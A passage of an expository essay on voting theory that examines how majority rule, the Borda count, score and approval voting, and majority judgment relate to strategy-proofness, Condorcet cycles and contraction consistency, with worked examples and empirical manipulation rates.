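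To see why majority rule then always has a winner, suppose majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. The first two majorities must share at least one voter, and she ranks the candidates xyz. By the same reasoning, somebody ranks them yzx and somebody else zxy. If the permitted set excludes even one of these orders, the majorities cannot form this cycle. Without ties, longer cycles are impossible too, because every longer cycle contains three candidates who form a cycle among themselves.

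Single-peaked preferences rule out a Condorcet cycle because a cycle among three candidates requires each of them to come last on somebody's ballot, and when the candidates lie on a line, nobody ranks the middle one last. A cycle also requires each candidate to come second on somebody's ballot, so it cannot arise if everybody ranks one of the three either first or last. Dasgupta and Maskin's earlier paper cites polls from the French presidential election of 2002, in which nearly everybody ranked Jean-Marie Le Pen either above or below both Jacques Chirac and Lionel Jospin.

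Coalitions cannot manipulate majority rule when preferences contain no cycles. Suppose that x is the Condorcet winner by strict majorities when everyone votes honestly, and that the members of a coalition all prefer y to x. The majority that prefers x to y then includes nobody from the coalition, so x still beats y whatever the coalition reports. Candidate y therefore cannot become the Condorcet winner.

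The proof that no other rule qualifies begins with two candidates, x and y. If a rule elects y when 60 per cent of voters prefer x and 40 per cent prefer y, it must elect x when 60 per cent prefer y, because it treats all voters alike and both candidates alike. In this second case, y supporters making up 20 per cent of the electorate can pretend to prefer x. Then 60 per cent of the ballots favour x, so the rule elects y, the candidate these voters prefer. A rule for two candidates that gives voters no incentive to misreport their preferences must therefore follow the majority.

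Contraction consistency extends the two-candidate argument to longer lists. If a rule elected y from a longer list even though a majority preferred x to y, it would also have to elect y when only x and y remained, which that argument rules out.

The result also holds under Dasgupta and Maskin's weaker version of strategy-proofness, which applies only to arbitrarily small coalitions. Their proof begins with a bare majority, where a few voters can reverse the outcome by lying, and extends the conclusion to larger majorities in small steps.

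Campbell and Kelly (2003), in *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, arrived at the same rule without assuming independence. They let voters hold any rankings, provided the combination has a strict Condorcet winner. With an odd number of voters and a finite list of at least three options, all of which can win, they show that every strategy-proof rule is either majority rule or a dictatorship. Under these conditions, a non-dictatorial strategy-proof rule therefore also satisfies contraction consistency.

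### False cycles

The proof that coalitions cannot manipulate majority rule assumes that a Condorcet winner still exists when some voters submit false ballots. Sometimes the form of the ballot ensures this. In an example from Dasgupta and Maskin, citizens choose how much of a public good to buy, with everybody paying an equal share. Each citizen names an amount and the town buys the median, so nobody can submit a ranking that is not single-peaked. Voters who rank all the candidates in a presidential election, however, can submit any ranking.

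Voters 4 and 5, who both want to replace Gore with Bush, can exploit this by burying Gore below Nader. Voter 4 reports Bush, Buchanan, Nader, Gore, and voter 5 reports Buchanan, Bush, Nader, Gore.

| Contest | Honest ballots | After voters 4 and 5 bury Gore |
|---|---|---|
| Gore against Bush | Gore, 3 to 2 | Gore, 3 to 2 |
| Bush against Nader | Bush, 3 to 2 | Bush, 3 to 2 |
| Gore against Nader | Gore, 4 to 1 | Nader, 3 to 2 |

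The ballots now show a cycle that does not exist in the voters' true preferences, and Gore is no longer the Condorcet winner. Whether the two voters gain depends on how officials choose a winner from a cycle.

Dasgupta and Maskin propose a random draw from the *Smith set*, the smallest group of candidates whose members each beat everyone outside the group by a majority. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that candidate. On the false ballots Buchanan loses to all three others, so the Smith set is Gore, Bush and Nader, and each has a one in three chance of winning.

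Voters 4 and 5 have exchanged a certain win for Gore for an equal chance of Bush (their favorite), Gore or Nader (their least favorite). The lie raises a voter's average result if she prefers Bush to Gore more strongly than she prefers Gore to Nader. Suppose voter 4 values Bush at 10, Gore at 3 and Nader at 0. The draw is worth 13/3 to her, or about 4.3, which is more than Gore's 3. If she values Gore at 6 instead, the draw is worth about 5.3, which is less than 6, so she does better by voting honestly.

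A false cycle always carries this kind of risk. Some candidate in the new Smith set must beat or tie with the honest winner, which can happen only if a member of the coalition has lied about which of the two she prefers. She really prefers the honest winner, so the draw may give her a result she likes less.

The 2020 article assumes that this possibility is enough to deter her, however small its probability. Under that assumption, majority rule completed by the random draw meets all the conditions as long as the true preferences contain no cycle, even if voters may submit any ranking. An earlier draft, *Elections and Strategic Voting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2019), states the assumption more openly by limiting the theorem to voters who are "sufficiently risk-averse". The deterrent is weakest for voters who see little difference between the worst candidate and the one who would win if they voted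 honestly, because they have the least to lose from lying.

Using the Borda count to choose a winner from a cycle removes chance, but this makes the lie more attractive. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first through fourth place, the false ballots give Bush 9 points, Gore 8, Nader 8 and Buchanan 5. Bush wins, so voters 4 and 5 get the result they wanted without risk.

Other fixed methods of settling cycles have the same weakness. Campbell and Kelly report that if a rule elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, and always picks a definite winner when there isn't, then a single voter can manipulate it in some profile that has a Condorcet winner.

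The ballots from Alaska show how large a coalition a false cycle might need in a real election. Begich led Sarah Palin by 37,599 votes head to head. If 18,800 of the voters who ranked Mary Peltola first and Begich second had moved Palin into second place, Palin would have beaten Begich by one vote. This would have created a cycle, because Begich beat Peltola and Peltola beat Palin. Under majority rule with a random draw, Peltola's chance of winning would have risen from zero to one in three, but so would that of Palin, whom these voters liked least.

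### How often real cycles occur

Genuine cycles appear to be rare. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a 2014 study by Sergey Popov, Anna Popova and Michel Regenwetter, which found "virtually no trace of a Condorcet paradox" in American Psychological Association presidential elections. They also cite evidence that William Gehrlein collected in a 2006 book.

Condorcet winners were also common in Durand's Netflix and FairVote profiles, although many of these profiles were not separate elections. More than nine in ten of the profiles had a Super Condorcet Winner, which is always a Condorcet winner too.

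Real voters do not always satisfy Dasgupta and Maskin's condition on permitted rankings. The Alaskan ballots contain all six possible orders of Begich, Palin and Peltola, including the three needed for each of the two possible cycles. A Condorcet winner existed because some orders were much more common than others. Campbell and Kelly's assumption, which concerns the whole profile, fits this election better than a ban on particular rankings.

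The Alaskan ballots are also weaker evidence about how people would vote under majority rule. Voters filled them in for an instant runoff, so they had no reason to create a false cycle. Some of them might have a reason to do so under majority rule.

### When voters name only a favourite

The median rule prevents false cycles because voters each name one candidate instead of submitting a ranking. But if their true preferences are not single-peaked, a voter can still gain by lying. Suppose that voter 1 dislikes both main parties and truly ranks the candidates Nader, Buchanan, Bush, Gore. If she names Nader, the median is Gore, her last choice, but she can make Bush the median by naming Buchanan.

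Yoshimura asks how much a voter must know to tell such a lie safely, meaning that it might improve the result and could not make it worse. Suppose voter 1 knows that three of the others will name Gore, Bush and Buchanan, but knows nothing about the fourth.

| Fourth voter names | Winner if voter 1 names Nader | Winner if voter 1 names Buchanan |
|---|---|---|
| Nader | Gore | Bush |
| Gore | Gore | Bush |
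| Bush | Bush | Bush |
| Buchanan | Bush | Buchanan |

The lie never hurts her and usually helps. If she knew only about the votes for Bush and Buchanan, lying would be risky, because the other two voters might both name Nader. Her honest vote would then elect Nader, while the lie would elect Bush.

With an odd number n of voters, a voter must know at least (n + 1)/2 other votes to lie safely under the median rule, which is 3 with five voters and 51 with 101. Yoshimura proves that no rule based only on favourites can require knowing more votes if it treats voters alike, respects unanimous votes, and never drops a winner because another voter has switched to it. Under the rule that elects the leftmost favourite, a voter needs to know only one other vote. For example, a voter who ranks Bush first, Nader second and Gore third, and who learns that somebody will name Gore, knows that Bush cannot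 win and can safely name Nader.

This measure can give very different results from the manipulation rate. Yoshimura considers a rule that keeps the status quo unless everybody names the same alternative. When there are more voters than options, it has the fewest manipulable profiles of any rule that uses only voters' favourites, treats voters alike and lets every option win. Yet a voter may need to know only one other vote to lie safely. If she knows that one person will not name her favourite alternative, that alternative cannot win, so she loses nothing by joining that person in naming a compromise.

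### Honest voting without contraction consistency

So far, honesty and contraction consistency have gone together. Honesty is possible without contraction consistency if the only permitted rankings are xyz, yzx and zxy, which form a Condorcet cycle. Majority rule may then have no winner, but *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count* (Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi 2006) shows that nobody can manipulate the Borda count, however officials break ties.

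In one example with a hundred voters, 35 rank the options xyz, 33 yzx and 32 zxy. If each ballot gives 2, 1 and 0 points, x wins with 102 points, against 101 for y and 97 for z. The 33 yzx voters would prefer either of the other options to x. Their ballots already give y a two-point lead over x, the most any ballot can give. The only other permitted ballot that ranks z above x is zxy, which gives z the same one-point lead over x as yzx does. If all 33 submitted it, x would still beat z by 135 points to 130.

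For any two options x and y, every permitted ballot that ranks x above y does so by the same number of places. A voter who prefers x to y can therefore change the gap between them only by reversing their order, which helps y.

But if y withdraws, z beats x by 65 votes to 35. The Borda count is strategy-proof on these preferences but still violates contraction consistency. Any rule that picks a single winner and follows the majority between two options would also violate it here, because each of the three options loses to another head to head.

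Arrow's IIA does hold here, because a ballot's order of x and y also fixes the gap between them, wherever z is placed. Barbie and colleagues show that the Borda count can also be non-manipulable where IIA fails. They permit only the rankings abcd, badc, cdab and dcba, and break ties in alphabetical order. On every ballot, a and d together get as many points as b and c together. This keeps the scores so close whenever a lie could matter that no voter gains by lying. Yet two ballots of abcd and one of dcba give a 6 points and d 3, while two of badc and one of dcba give a 4 and d 5. The collective order of a and d reverses even though each voter ranks them the same way in both cases.

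Neither example contradicts the proof that strategy-proofness implies both conditions, because that proof applies when voters can submit any strict ranking. When preferences are restricted, the ballots that would show a rule's dependence on a third option may be excluded.

The Borda count's protection against manipulation depends heavily on limiting which rankings voters may submit. If they may submit any ranking, 6 of the 33 voters in the second group can report zyx instead of yzx. Then z wins with 103 points, one more than x, and these voters get their second choice instead of their third. Barbie and colleagues prove that if every option comes first in at least one permitted ranking, and the protection has to hold however ties are broken, the permitted rankings must consist of one ranking and its rotations. With four options, this leaves 4 of the 24 possible rankings, whereas a left-right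 order allows 8.

In a 2019 draft, Dasgupta and Maskin show how much a designer gains by dropping contraction consistency. They keep their other conditions and consider three candidates, each of whom comes second in at least one permitted ranking. Only majority rule and the Borda count can then satisfy the remaining conditions. The Borda count is the only rule that does so when the permitted rankings are xyz, yzx and zxy, and if any fourth ranking is added, no rule does. When the permitted rankings contain no cycle, majority rule is still the only rule that satisfies the conditions.

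## Score and approval voting: independence without strategy-proofness

The rules discussed so far use first choices or rankings, which don't show how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another. Maskin defended the Borda count as a way to estimate that strength from the number of candidates the voter ranks between the two. A more direct method is to ask voters to grade the candidates.

Under *score voting*, also called range voting, each voter grades every candidate on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total wins. *Approval voting* has only two grades. A voter approves as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Two American cities have adopted it, Fargo in 2018 and Saint Louis in 2020 (Igersheim, Durand and colleagues, 2022, *Comparing Voting Methods*). *Majority judgment*, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki devised,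 uses grades in words, such as Excellent or Poor, and elects the candidate with the best median grade.

### If every grade stays fixed

Under score voting, a candidate's total depends only on that candidate's own grades. If a losing candidate withdraws, the other totals stay the same, so the winner still wins. The same is true of approval counts and median grades. All three rules therefore satisfy contraction consistency as long as nobody changes a grade. They also avoid Condorcet cycles, because totals and medians always put the candidates in a consistent order.

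Arrow's theorem does not exclude this, because it concerns procedures that use only rankings. Dasgupta and Maskin state this restriction as a separate axiom, *ordinality*, under which the winner may depend on how voters rank the candidates but not on how strongly they prefer one to another. Score voting violates ordinality, since a voter who changes her grades for x and y from 8 and 7 to 10 and 1 can change the winner without changing her ranking.

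For the same reason, score voting fails Arrow's IIA as he worded it. It satisfies a version for grades, in which the collective order of x and y depends only on the grades that voters give to x and y. Arrow left grades out because he thought there was no reliable way to find out how strongly a voter prefers x to y, whereas one can find out which she prefers by offering her the choice.

### Exaggeration

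Suppose x and y are the only candidates, and a voter's honest scores on a scale from 1 to 10 are 8 for x and 7 for y. The other voters have put y three points ahead. If she scores honestly, y wins by two points. If she gives x a 10 and y a 1 instead, x wins by six.

In the Borda examples, voters manipulated the result by moving a third candidate on their ballots. That tactic cannot work under score voting, because a voter's grade for z does not affect the totals of x and y. But she can still misreport her grades for x and y, and independence does not prevent that.

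If every voter in a two-candidate race exaggerates as much as possible, each ballot gives one candidate the top grade and the other the bottom grade. The candidate whom more voters prefer then wins, as in an ordinary majority vote. The ballots no longer show how strongly voters prefer one candidate to the other, which was the reason for asking for grades.

Dasgupta and Maskin prove that the problem affects every rule of this kind. Any rule that is strategy-proof and decisive (it names a single winner apart from rare exact ties) must satisfy ordinality, again leaving aside rare ties.

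Suppose, to the contrary, that two profiles contain the same rankings but different grades, and that the rule elects different winners. Starting from the first profile, we take all the voters who share one ranking and replace their grades with those they have in the second profile. We then do the same for each of the other rankings in turn, until every voter has the grades from the second profile.

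The winner must change at some step, say from x to y. The voters whose grades change at that step all have the same ranking, and the step does not alter it.

- If they prefer y to x, they would gain by submitting the new grades when the old ones are honest.
- If they prefer x to y, they would gain by submitting the old grades when the new ones are honest.

Either way, a coalition can manipulate the rule, which contradicts the assumption that it is strategy-proof. The proof also works for small coalitions, since we can change a few voters' grades at a time.

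Approval voting fails because voters with the same ranking can approve different sets of candidates. Majority judgment fails because grades that express the same rankings can have different medians. Using grades does not avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem either, because a strategy-proof rule would have to depend only on the rankings the grades express, and the theorem already covers rules that use rankings.

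### When voters stretch their grades

Score voting also satisfies independence only if voters keep the same grades when the list of candidates changes. In this example, five voters grade the candidates from 0 to 10.

| Number of voters | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 30 | 44 | 10 |

Candidate y wins by 44 points to 30. If z withdraws and the grades stay fixed, y still wins by the same score. But the first three voters may stretch their grades to cover the full scale again, giving x 10 and y 0. The other two already give y 10 and x 0. Candidate x then wins by 30 to 20, so the withdrawal of a losing candidate has changed the winner.

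The three voters might honestly give y a 0 once z is gone, if they use 0 to mean "the worst candidate standing". They also have a strategic reason to do so. While z is in the race, a 0 for y would put y level with z, the candidate they like least, but after z leaves, it can't hurt them. Two of them are enough, since y's total then falls to 28.

Approval voting has the same weakness. Suppose the three voters approve x and y to stop z, and the other two approve only y. Then y wins by five approvals to three. If z withdraws, the three can approve only x, and x wins by three to two.

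Under majority judgment, x would win the example in the table with or without z, because x's median is 10 and y's is 8. But suppose one of the three voters had graded z 10, x 6 and y 0. The medians would then be 8 for y, 6 for x and 5 for z, so y would win. If z withdrew and everyone rescaled their grades to use the full range from 0 to 10, the medians would be 10 for x and 0 for y, so x would win.

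Dasgupta and Maskin count score voting among the rules that satisfy contraction consistency. They assume that a voter's grades follow from her preferences over all potential candidates, regardless of who stands, which rules out stretching.

Some versions of score voting do the stretching automatically. *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control* (2010) introduces one, on the grounds that a voter who wants the most influence would always give her favourite the top grade and her least preferred candidate a 0. If M is the highest grade on her ballot, m the lowest and k the top of the scale, then officials convert each grade s to

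k × (s − m) / (M − m),

the formula given in *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026). They ignore ballots that give every candidate the same grade. The 2010 paper shows that this version violates independence even if no voter changes her mind. In its example, a wins with 14 points against 12 for b and 8 for c. If c drops out, the formula stretches some of the remaining grades, which raises b to 16 points and makes b the winner.

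Without normalisation, a voter who uses only the middle of the scale has less influence than one who uses all of it. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022), which examines voters who each score only some of the options, describes normalising the scores as the simplest way to stop a voter's choice of scale from affecting the result. In score voting, normalising removes one advantage of exaggerating, but the rule no longer satisfies contraction consistency.

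### Approval voting with two classes of candidate

Approval voting looks better if voters make few distinctions. In *Approval Voting* (1978), Brams and Fishburn analysed which ballots a sensible voter would consider. They excluded any ballot if another permitted ballot never gives her a worse result, however the others vote, and sometimes gives her a better one. Under approval voting, the remaining ballots are those that approve all her favourites and none of her least preferred candidates.

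If a voter sees only two classes of candidate, good and bad, and is indifferent within each class, she never has a reason to do anything other than approve all the good ones, so approval voting is strategy-proof for her. If every voter sees only two classes, approval voting also elects a Condorcet winner, allowing for ties.

Contraction consistency also holds here. When a loser withdraws, each voter's good candidates are still good, so she has no reason to change her approvals. If only good or only bad candidates are left, her ballot no longer distinguishes between them. This does not contradict Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem, which assumes that nobody is indifferent. With two classes, the voter's ranking determines whom she approves.

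A voter with three classes must decide whether to approve the middle one, and the better choice may depend on how others vote, so approval voting is no longer strategy-proof. Brams and Fishburn show that it is still *sincere*, meaning the voter never has a reason to approve a candidate while rejecting one she prefers. Plurality is not sincere for three-class voters, because they can gain by compromising. Among the systems Brams and Fishburn compare, all of which use a single unranked ballot, only approval voting is strategy-proof for every two-class voter and sincere for every three-class voter.

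Sincerity also fails with four or more classes. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates a, b, c, d, while all the others put a and b in one class and c and d in another. Then a and b have equal votes, as do c and d. The first voter does not know which pair is ahead, but expects it to lead by more than one vote.

| Candidates she approves | Result if a and b lead | Result if c and d lead |
|---|---|---|
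| a | a wins | c and d tie |
| a and b | a and b tie | c and d tie |
| a and c | a wins | c wins |
| a, b and c | a and b tie | c wins |

Approving a and c gives her the best available result in both cases, although she prefers b to c.

Brams and Fishburn's practical example is the 1970 US Senate election in New York. The conservative James Buckley won under plurality with 39 per cent, while two more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, split most of the remaining vote, with 37 and 24 per cent. They cite an estimate that Goodell would have won under approval voting, with about 59 per cent of voters approving of him and about 55 per cent approving of each of the others. The estimate depends on how many voters would have approved a second candidate.

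### Medians and a shared language of grades

Balinski and Laraki's defence of majority judgment rests on the median and on the meaning of the grades. Laraki (2022), in *Electoral reform*, explains the count using a French poll from April 2012, in which 737 people graded the presidential candidates on seven levels. A candidate's *majority grade* is the highest grade for which a majority of voters gave the candidate that grade or a better one. François Hollande and François Bayrou both had the majority grade Good. Majority judgment breaks the tie by comparing how many voters graded each man above Good and how many graded him below it.

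| Candidate | Above Good | Good | Below Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollande | 45.05% | 11.67% | 43.28% |
| Bayrou | 34.06% | 25.24% | 40.71% |

The largest of the four dissenting groups is the 45.05 per cent who placed Hollande above Good, so he finishes first. If the largest group had placed him below Good, he would have finished behind Bayrou.

Judges in some sports discard the highest and lowest marks before averaging the rest, so that one biased judge has less influence. Laraki presents majority judgment as the extreme version of this method. A voter who already grades x above x's median cannot help x by grading it higher, just as a voter to the right of the median in a left-right election cannot move the median further right by naming a more extreme candidate.

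Suppose that y is ahead because its median grade is higher than x's, and that a voter grades x above y. She can raise x's median only if she graded x at or below it, and she can lower y's median only if she graded y at or above it. Both conditions cannot hold, because she would then have graded y above x. She may therefore be able to raise x's median or lower y's, but not both, whereas under score voting she can usually raise x's score and lower y's.

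Manipulation is still possible. Suppose one voter's honest grades are 8 for x and 7 for y, while four others give x grades of 4, 6, 6 and 9 and y grades of 3, 5, 7 and 9. Candidate y wins with a median of 7 against 6. If the first voter lowers y's grade to 1, y's median falls to 5 and x wins.

Another of Laraki's examples shows why he prefers grades to majority rule and also why coalitions can manipulate them.

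| Share of voters | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Excellent | Acceptable |
| 30% | Excellent | Inadequate |
| 36% | Acceptable | Excellent |
| 24% | Inadequate | Acceptable |

Candidate A has more Excellent grades than B and fewer Inadequate ones, and Laraki argues that any good method must elect A. Majority judgment does, but 60 per cent of the voters prefer B. B would win if just over 4 per cent of all voters, drawn from the 24 per cent in the last row, raised B from Acceptable to Excellent. Score voting, which uses the total rather than the median, gives more protection in this case. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, A would also win if everyone voted honestly, by 116 points to 106 per hundred voters, but overturning that result would take just over 10 per cent of voters.

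Laraki nevertheless calls score voting and similar methods the most manipulable of all. The limit on what one voter can do supports his preference for medians, but comparing the rules in real elections requires measured manipulation rates.

The argument about shared meaning bears more directly on independence. If "Good" describes a candidate's merit rather than how the candidate compares with the others, a voter has no reason to change that grade when another candidate withdraws. A passage from Balinski and Laraki's book, quoted in the lecture slides *Voting Theory and Fair Division*, separates grades from preferences, since a judge may dislike a wine and still grade it highly for its merits. Critics reply that voters do not all mean the same thing by a grade. Laraki answers that two voters who grade a candidate "Excellent" have more in common than two who merely rank that candidate first.

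Contraction consistency only requires each voter to keep her own grades the same when the list of candidates changes, so voters don't have to agree on what "Good" means. As evidence that voters' grades are stable, Laraki cites Pew Research Center surveys that asked Americans four times in 2016 what kind of president each candidate would make. The share who answered "great" or "good" for Hillary Clinton was 35 per cent in January, 33 in March, 31 in August and 35 in October. For Donald Trump it was 31, 26, 27 and 26. The grades barely moved between March and August, while their remaining rivals for the party nominations left the race. But these were polls, in which respondents could not change the winner by exaggerating their grades.

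### How people grade when the list changes

Igersheim and colleagues tested the effect of the candidate list more directly in the week before the 2016 presidential election. They asked 2,347 Americans to vote under several rules and randomly assigned each of them a list of either four or nine candidates. The longer list added Bernie Sanders, Ted Cruz and three others. The score ballot ran from 0 to 5.

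| Candidate | Average score, four candidates | Average score, nine candidates | Approvals, four candidates | Approvals, nine candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 2.33 | 2.32 | 50.1% | 39.8% |
| Trump | 1.89 | 2.00 | 42.0% | 33.7% |
| Johnson | 1.59 | 1.50 | 20.7% | 12.2% |
| Stein | 1.30 | 1.21 | 11.5% | 5.1% |

The average scores hardly changed, as defenders of score voting would hope. Approvals fell for all four candidates because many voters approved only one candidate, whether four were standing (74 per cent of voters) or nine (49 per cent). If such a voter prefers one of the added candidates, she moves her only approval to that candidate, as she would move her vote under plurality. In similar French experiments, no more than about a quarter of voters approved only one candidate, so the effect may be weaker where voters are used to larger fields.

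The order of the four candidates stayed the same under both rules. Sanders came first on the longer score ballot with 2.72, but a new candidate who wins is not a spoiler. Under approval voting, he and Clinton were nearly tied. The survey therefore showed no violation of contraction consistency, although the fall in approvals could change the winner of a closer race.

Respondents also reported how much they honestly wanted each candidate to be elected, on the same scale from 0 to 5. The difference between these grades and the score ballots measures exaggeration. On average, Sanders's grade was 0.37 points higher on the ballots than in the honest answers, and Cruz's was 0.40 higher. Among people who honestly gave Sanders a 5 and Clinton less, Clinton's average grade was 0.33 higher on the ballots. Igersheim and colleagues interpret such increases as signs that voters overstate their support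 for candidates from their own camp. But a fully strategic voter in a large election would use only 0 and 5, and many respondents used the grades in between. Sanders won on both the honest grades and the ballots.

This is evidence that people exaggerate less than they could, at least in a survey whose result has no consequences and where no campaign tells them how to vote. It is weaker evidence that they would not stretch their grades. Both lists included Clinton and Trump, who each received many 0s and many 5s, so adding five candidates gave most of these voters no reason to move either end of their scale. In the five-voter example, the winner changed because the candidate at the bottom of three voters' scales withdrew. A closer test would remove Trump from the longer list and check whether Clinton's supporters then gave Sanders lower grades.

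## How often real ballots can be manipulated under each rule

If violations of independence made rules easier to manipulate, the rules that most often produce spoilers would also have the highest manipulation rates. Testing this requires counting, for each rule, the elections with spoilers and the profiles that some coalition can manipulate.

Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, counted manipulable profiles under twenty ranking rules in the Netflix and FairVote datasets. The FairVote profiles come from American instant-runoff elections with 3 to 11 candidates. In the Netflix profiles, the candidates are films and the voters are users who rated all of them from one to five stars. These users had little reason to exaggerate because they had no election to influence. Random draws determine the order of films that a Netflix user rated equally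 and of candidates that a FairVote voter left unranked.

For each profile and rule, a program checks whether any coalition could elect a candidate its members prefer to the honest winner, assuming everyone else votes honestly.

Instant runoff has the lowest rates. In Durand's earlier study of the same data, coalitions could manipulate it in about 4 per cent of the profiles in each dataset. Its rate stays below 12 per cent in the Netflix profiles, whatever the number of candidates.

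### Three families of Condorcet rules

Most of the other rules elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and differ in how they settle a cycle.

- Maximin elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head score is highest. Ranked Pairs accepts majorities from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. Schulze compares chains of majorities by their weakest links. Young elects the candidate who could become the Condorcet winner after the removal of the fewest voters.
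- Baldwin repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score, and Nanson eliminates everybody with a below-average score. Kemeny looks for the collective ranking that contradicts the fewest individual preferences between pairs. Dodgson elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner.
- Black elects the Borda winner. Copeland counts head-to-head victories. Slater looks for the collective ranking that contradicts the fewest majorities.

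The rules fall into the same three groups when compared by manipulation rate. In profiles with at least five candidates, the rates within the Maximin group differ by less than half a percentage point in both datasets. The same is true of the Baldwin group, apart from some profiles that the program could not classify under Dodgson. Within the Black group, the rates differ by at most 1 point in the Netflix profiles and by 1 to 4 points in the FairVote profiles.

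Durand derives the grouping from the same model he used to explain why instant runoff resists manipulation. In that model, a share θ of the voters have the same ranking, with candidate 1 first and candidate 2 second. Each rule has a threshold for θ, and when θ is below it, some coalition can almost always manipulate a large election.

| Rules | Threshold, 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
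|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plurality with runoff | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Maximin, Ranked Pairs, Schulze, Young | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny, Dodgson | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Plurality | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Black, Slater, Copeland | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Coombs (repeatedly eliminates whoever has most last places) | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Bucklin (best median place) | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
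| Borda | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Kim–Roush (eliminates everyone with more last places than average) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Veto (fewest last places) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(With three candidates the thresholds for Slater and Copeland depend on how officials break ties.)

Although the model has no parameters fitted to the data, with five candidates it ranks the rules in nearly the same order as their measured manipulability rates in both datasets. It also predicts how the order changes as candidates are added. Plurality with runoff is identical to instant runoff with three candidates, but the model predicts that it becomes more manipulable than Maximin with more than nine. In the Netflix profiles, this happens between seven and eight candidates. As predicted, Plurality starts out as manipulable as Maximin and Baldwin and becomes more manipulable than Black.

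The Borda count deteriorates most among the well-known rules. Suppose that there are ten candidates, that 70 per cent of voters share the common ranking, and that half of the others prefer candidate 2 to candidate 1. If those 15 per cent rank candidate 2 first and candidate 1 last, candidate 2 averages 7.35 points per voter and candidate 1 averages 7.25. Candidate 1 loses despite being the favourite of more than 70 per cent of voters, because each ballot that ranks candidate 2 first and candidate 1 last offsets nine ballots with the common ranking.

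The model is less accurate for rules that use the lower places on the ballot. Coombs is more manipulable in the Netflix profiles than the model predicts. Bucklin is more manipulable than predicted with three candidates and less so with larger fields. Veto and Kim–Roush have almost identical rates despite their different thresholds. Durand suspects that the common ranking causes these errors. It strengthens candidate 1 by adding first places, but still gives candidate 1 as many last places as candidates in the middle of the ranking.

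The order of the rules differs much less between the two datasets than the rates do, and the rates are considerably lower on average in the FairVote profiles. One reason is that a majority of voters share a first choice in 37 per cent of the FairVote profiles, compared with 5 per cent of the Netflix profiles. No coalition can defeat a candidate whom a majority rank first under plurality, instant runoff or any rule that elects the Condorcet winner.

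### How the families respond to burying

A false cycle helps a coalition only if the rule resolves it in the coalition's favour. In a four-candidate example using Durand's model, everyone who prefers candidate 2 to candidate 1 ranks candidate 2 first and candidate 1 last. The table gives shares of all voters.

| θ | Share ranking 2 above 1 | Share still ranking 1 above 3 | Maximin winner | Black winner |
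|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 47% | 1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 35% | 53% | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the lie makes candidate 1 appear to lose to candidate 3 by 60 to 40. Candidate 2's worst result is a narrower loss, 55 to 45 against candidate 1, so candidate 2 wins under Maximin.

In the second row, the lie still produces a cycle, but candidate 1's false defeat is now narrower than candidate 2's real one, so Maximin elects candidate 1. Black's rule uses the Borda count when there is a cycle, and candidate 1 loses so many points from being buried that candidate 2 wins.

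In the third row, candidate 1 still beats every rival on the false ballots, so the coalition fails under any rule that elects the Condorcet winner.

Both rules are applied to the same profiles, and both elect candidate 1 if everyone votes honestly. Neither has a spoiler in any of the three rows, since candidate 1 would still win if any of the other candidates dropped out. The rules differ in manipulability only because they handle cycles differently, and a cycle appears here only when some voters cast dishonest ballots.

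### Removing the spoilers

*Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) comes close to a controlled experiment on the claim. It uses 610 German surveys from 1977 to 2008 in which people graded politicians, and treats every set of three politicians in a survey as an election, giving 126,637 elections. The grades also imply rankings, so the study could test score voting and ranking rules on the same voters.

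They tested many rules both in their original form and with a *Condorcet provision*, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise applies the original rule. With three candidates, a rule with the provision can have a spoiler only if the voters' honest preferences form a cycle. A cycle always produces a spoiler, because whoever wins would lose head to head to one of the other two. Apart from ties, all rules with the provision therefore have spoilers in the same elections, which are rare.

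The table shows manipulation rates for rules that give one point for a first place, none for a third, and a varying amount for a second.

| Value of a second place | Most points wins | Same, with Condorcet provision | Fewest points eliminated, then a majority vote | Same, with Condorcet provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5% (plurality) | 20.0% | 2.0% (instant runoff) | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 37.7% (Borda) | 23.1% (Black) | 15.6% (Baldwin) | 15.6% |
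| 1 | 44.9% (veto) | 13.9% | 34.3% (Coombs) | 23.7% |

With the provision, the rates range from 2.0 to 23.7 per cent. They would all be about equally low if spoilers were what made rules manipulable. The provision lowers the Borda count's rate by about 15 points but plurality's by only 2.5, although plurality is notorious for its spoilers. It makes no difference to instant runoff's rate, and Baldwin elects the Condorcet winner even without it.

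Green-Armytage and colleagues also prove that the provision cannot do any harm under any rule that lets a majority elect whomever it likes if it knows the other ballots. This covers nearly all the rules they tested, including plurality, the Borda count and instant runoff, but not veto.

Suppose such a rule elects w and no coalition can change that. Then w must be the Condorcet winner (ignoring ties), because otherwise a majority would prefer another candidate and could elect them. So w also wins with the provision. A coalition that wants y instead cannot make y the Condorcet winner, because the majority that prefers w to y is outside the coalition. It would have to create a false cycle and rely on the original rule to pick y. But then the same ballots would have elected y under the original rule, contradicting the assumption that no coalition could change the result.

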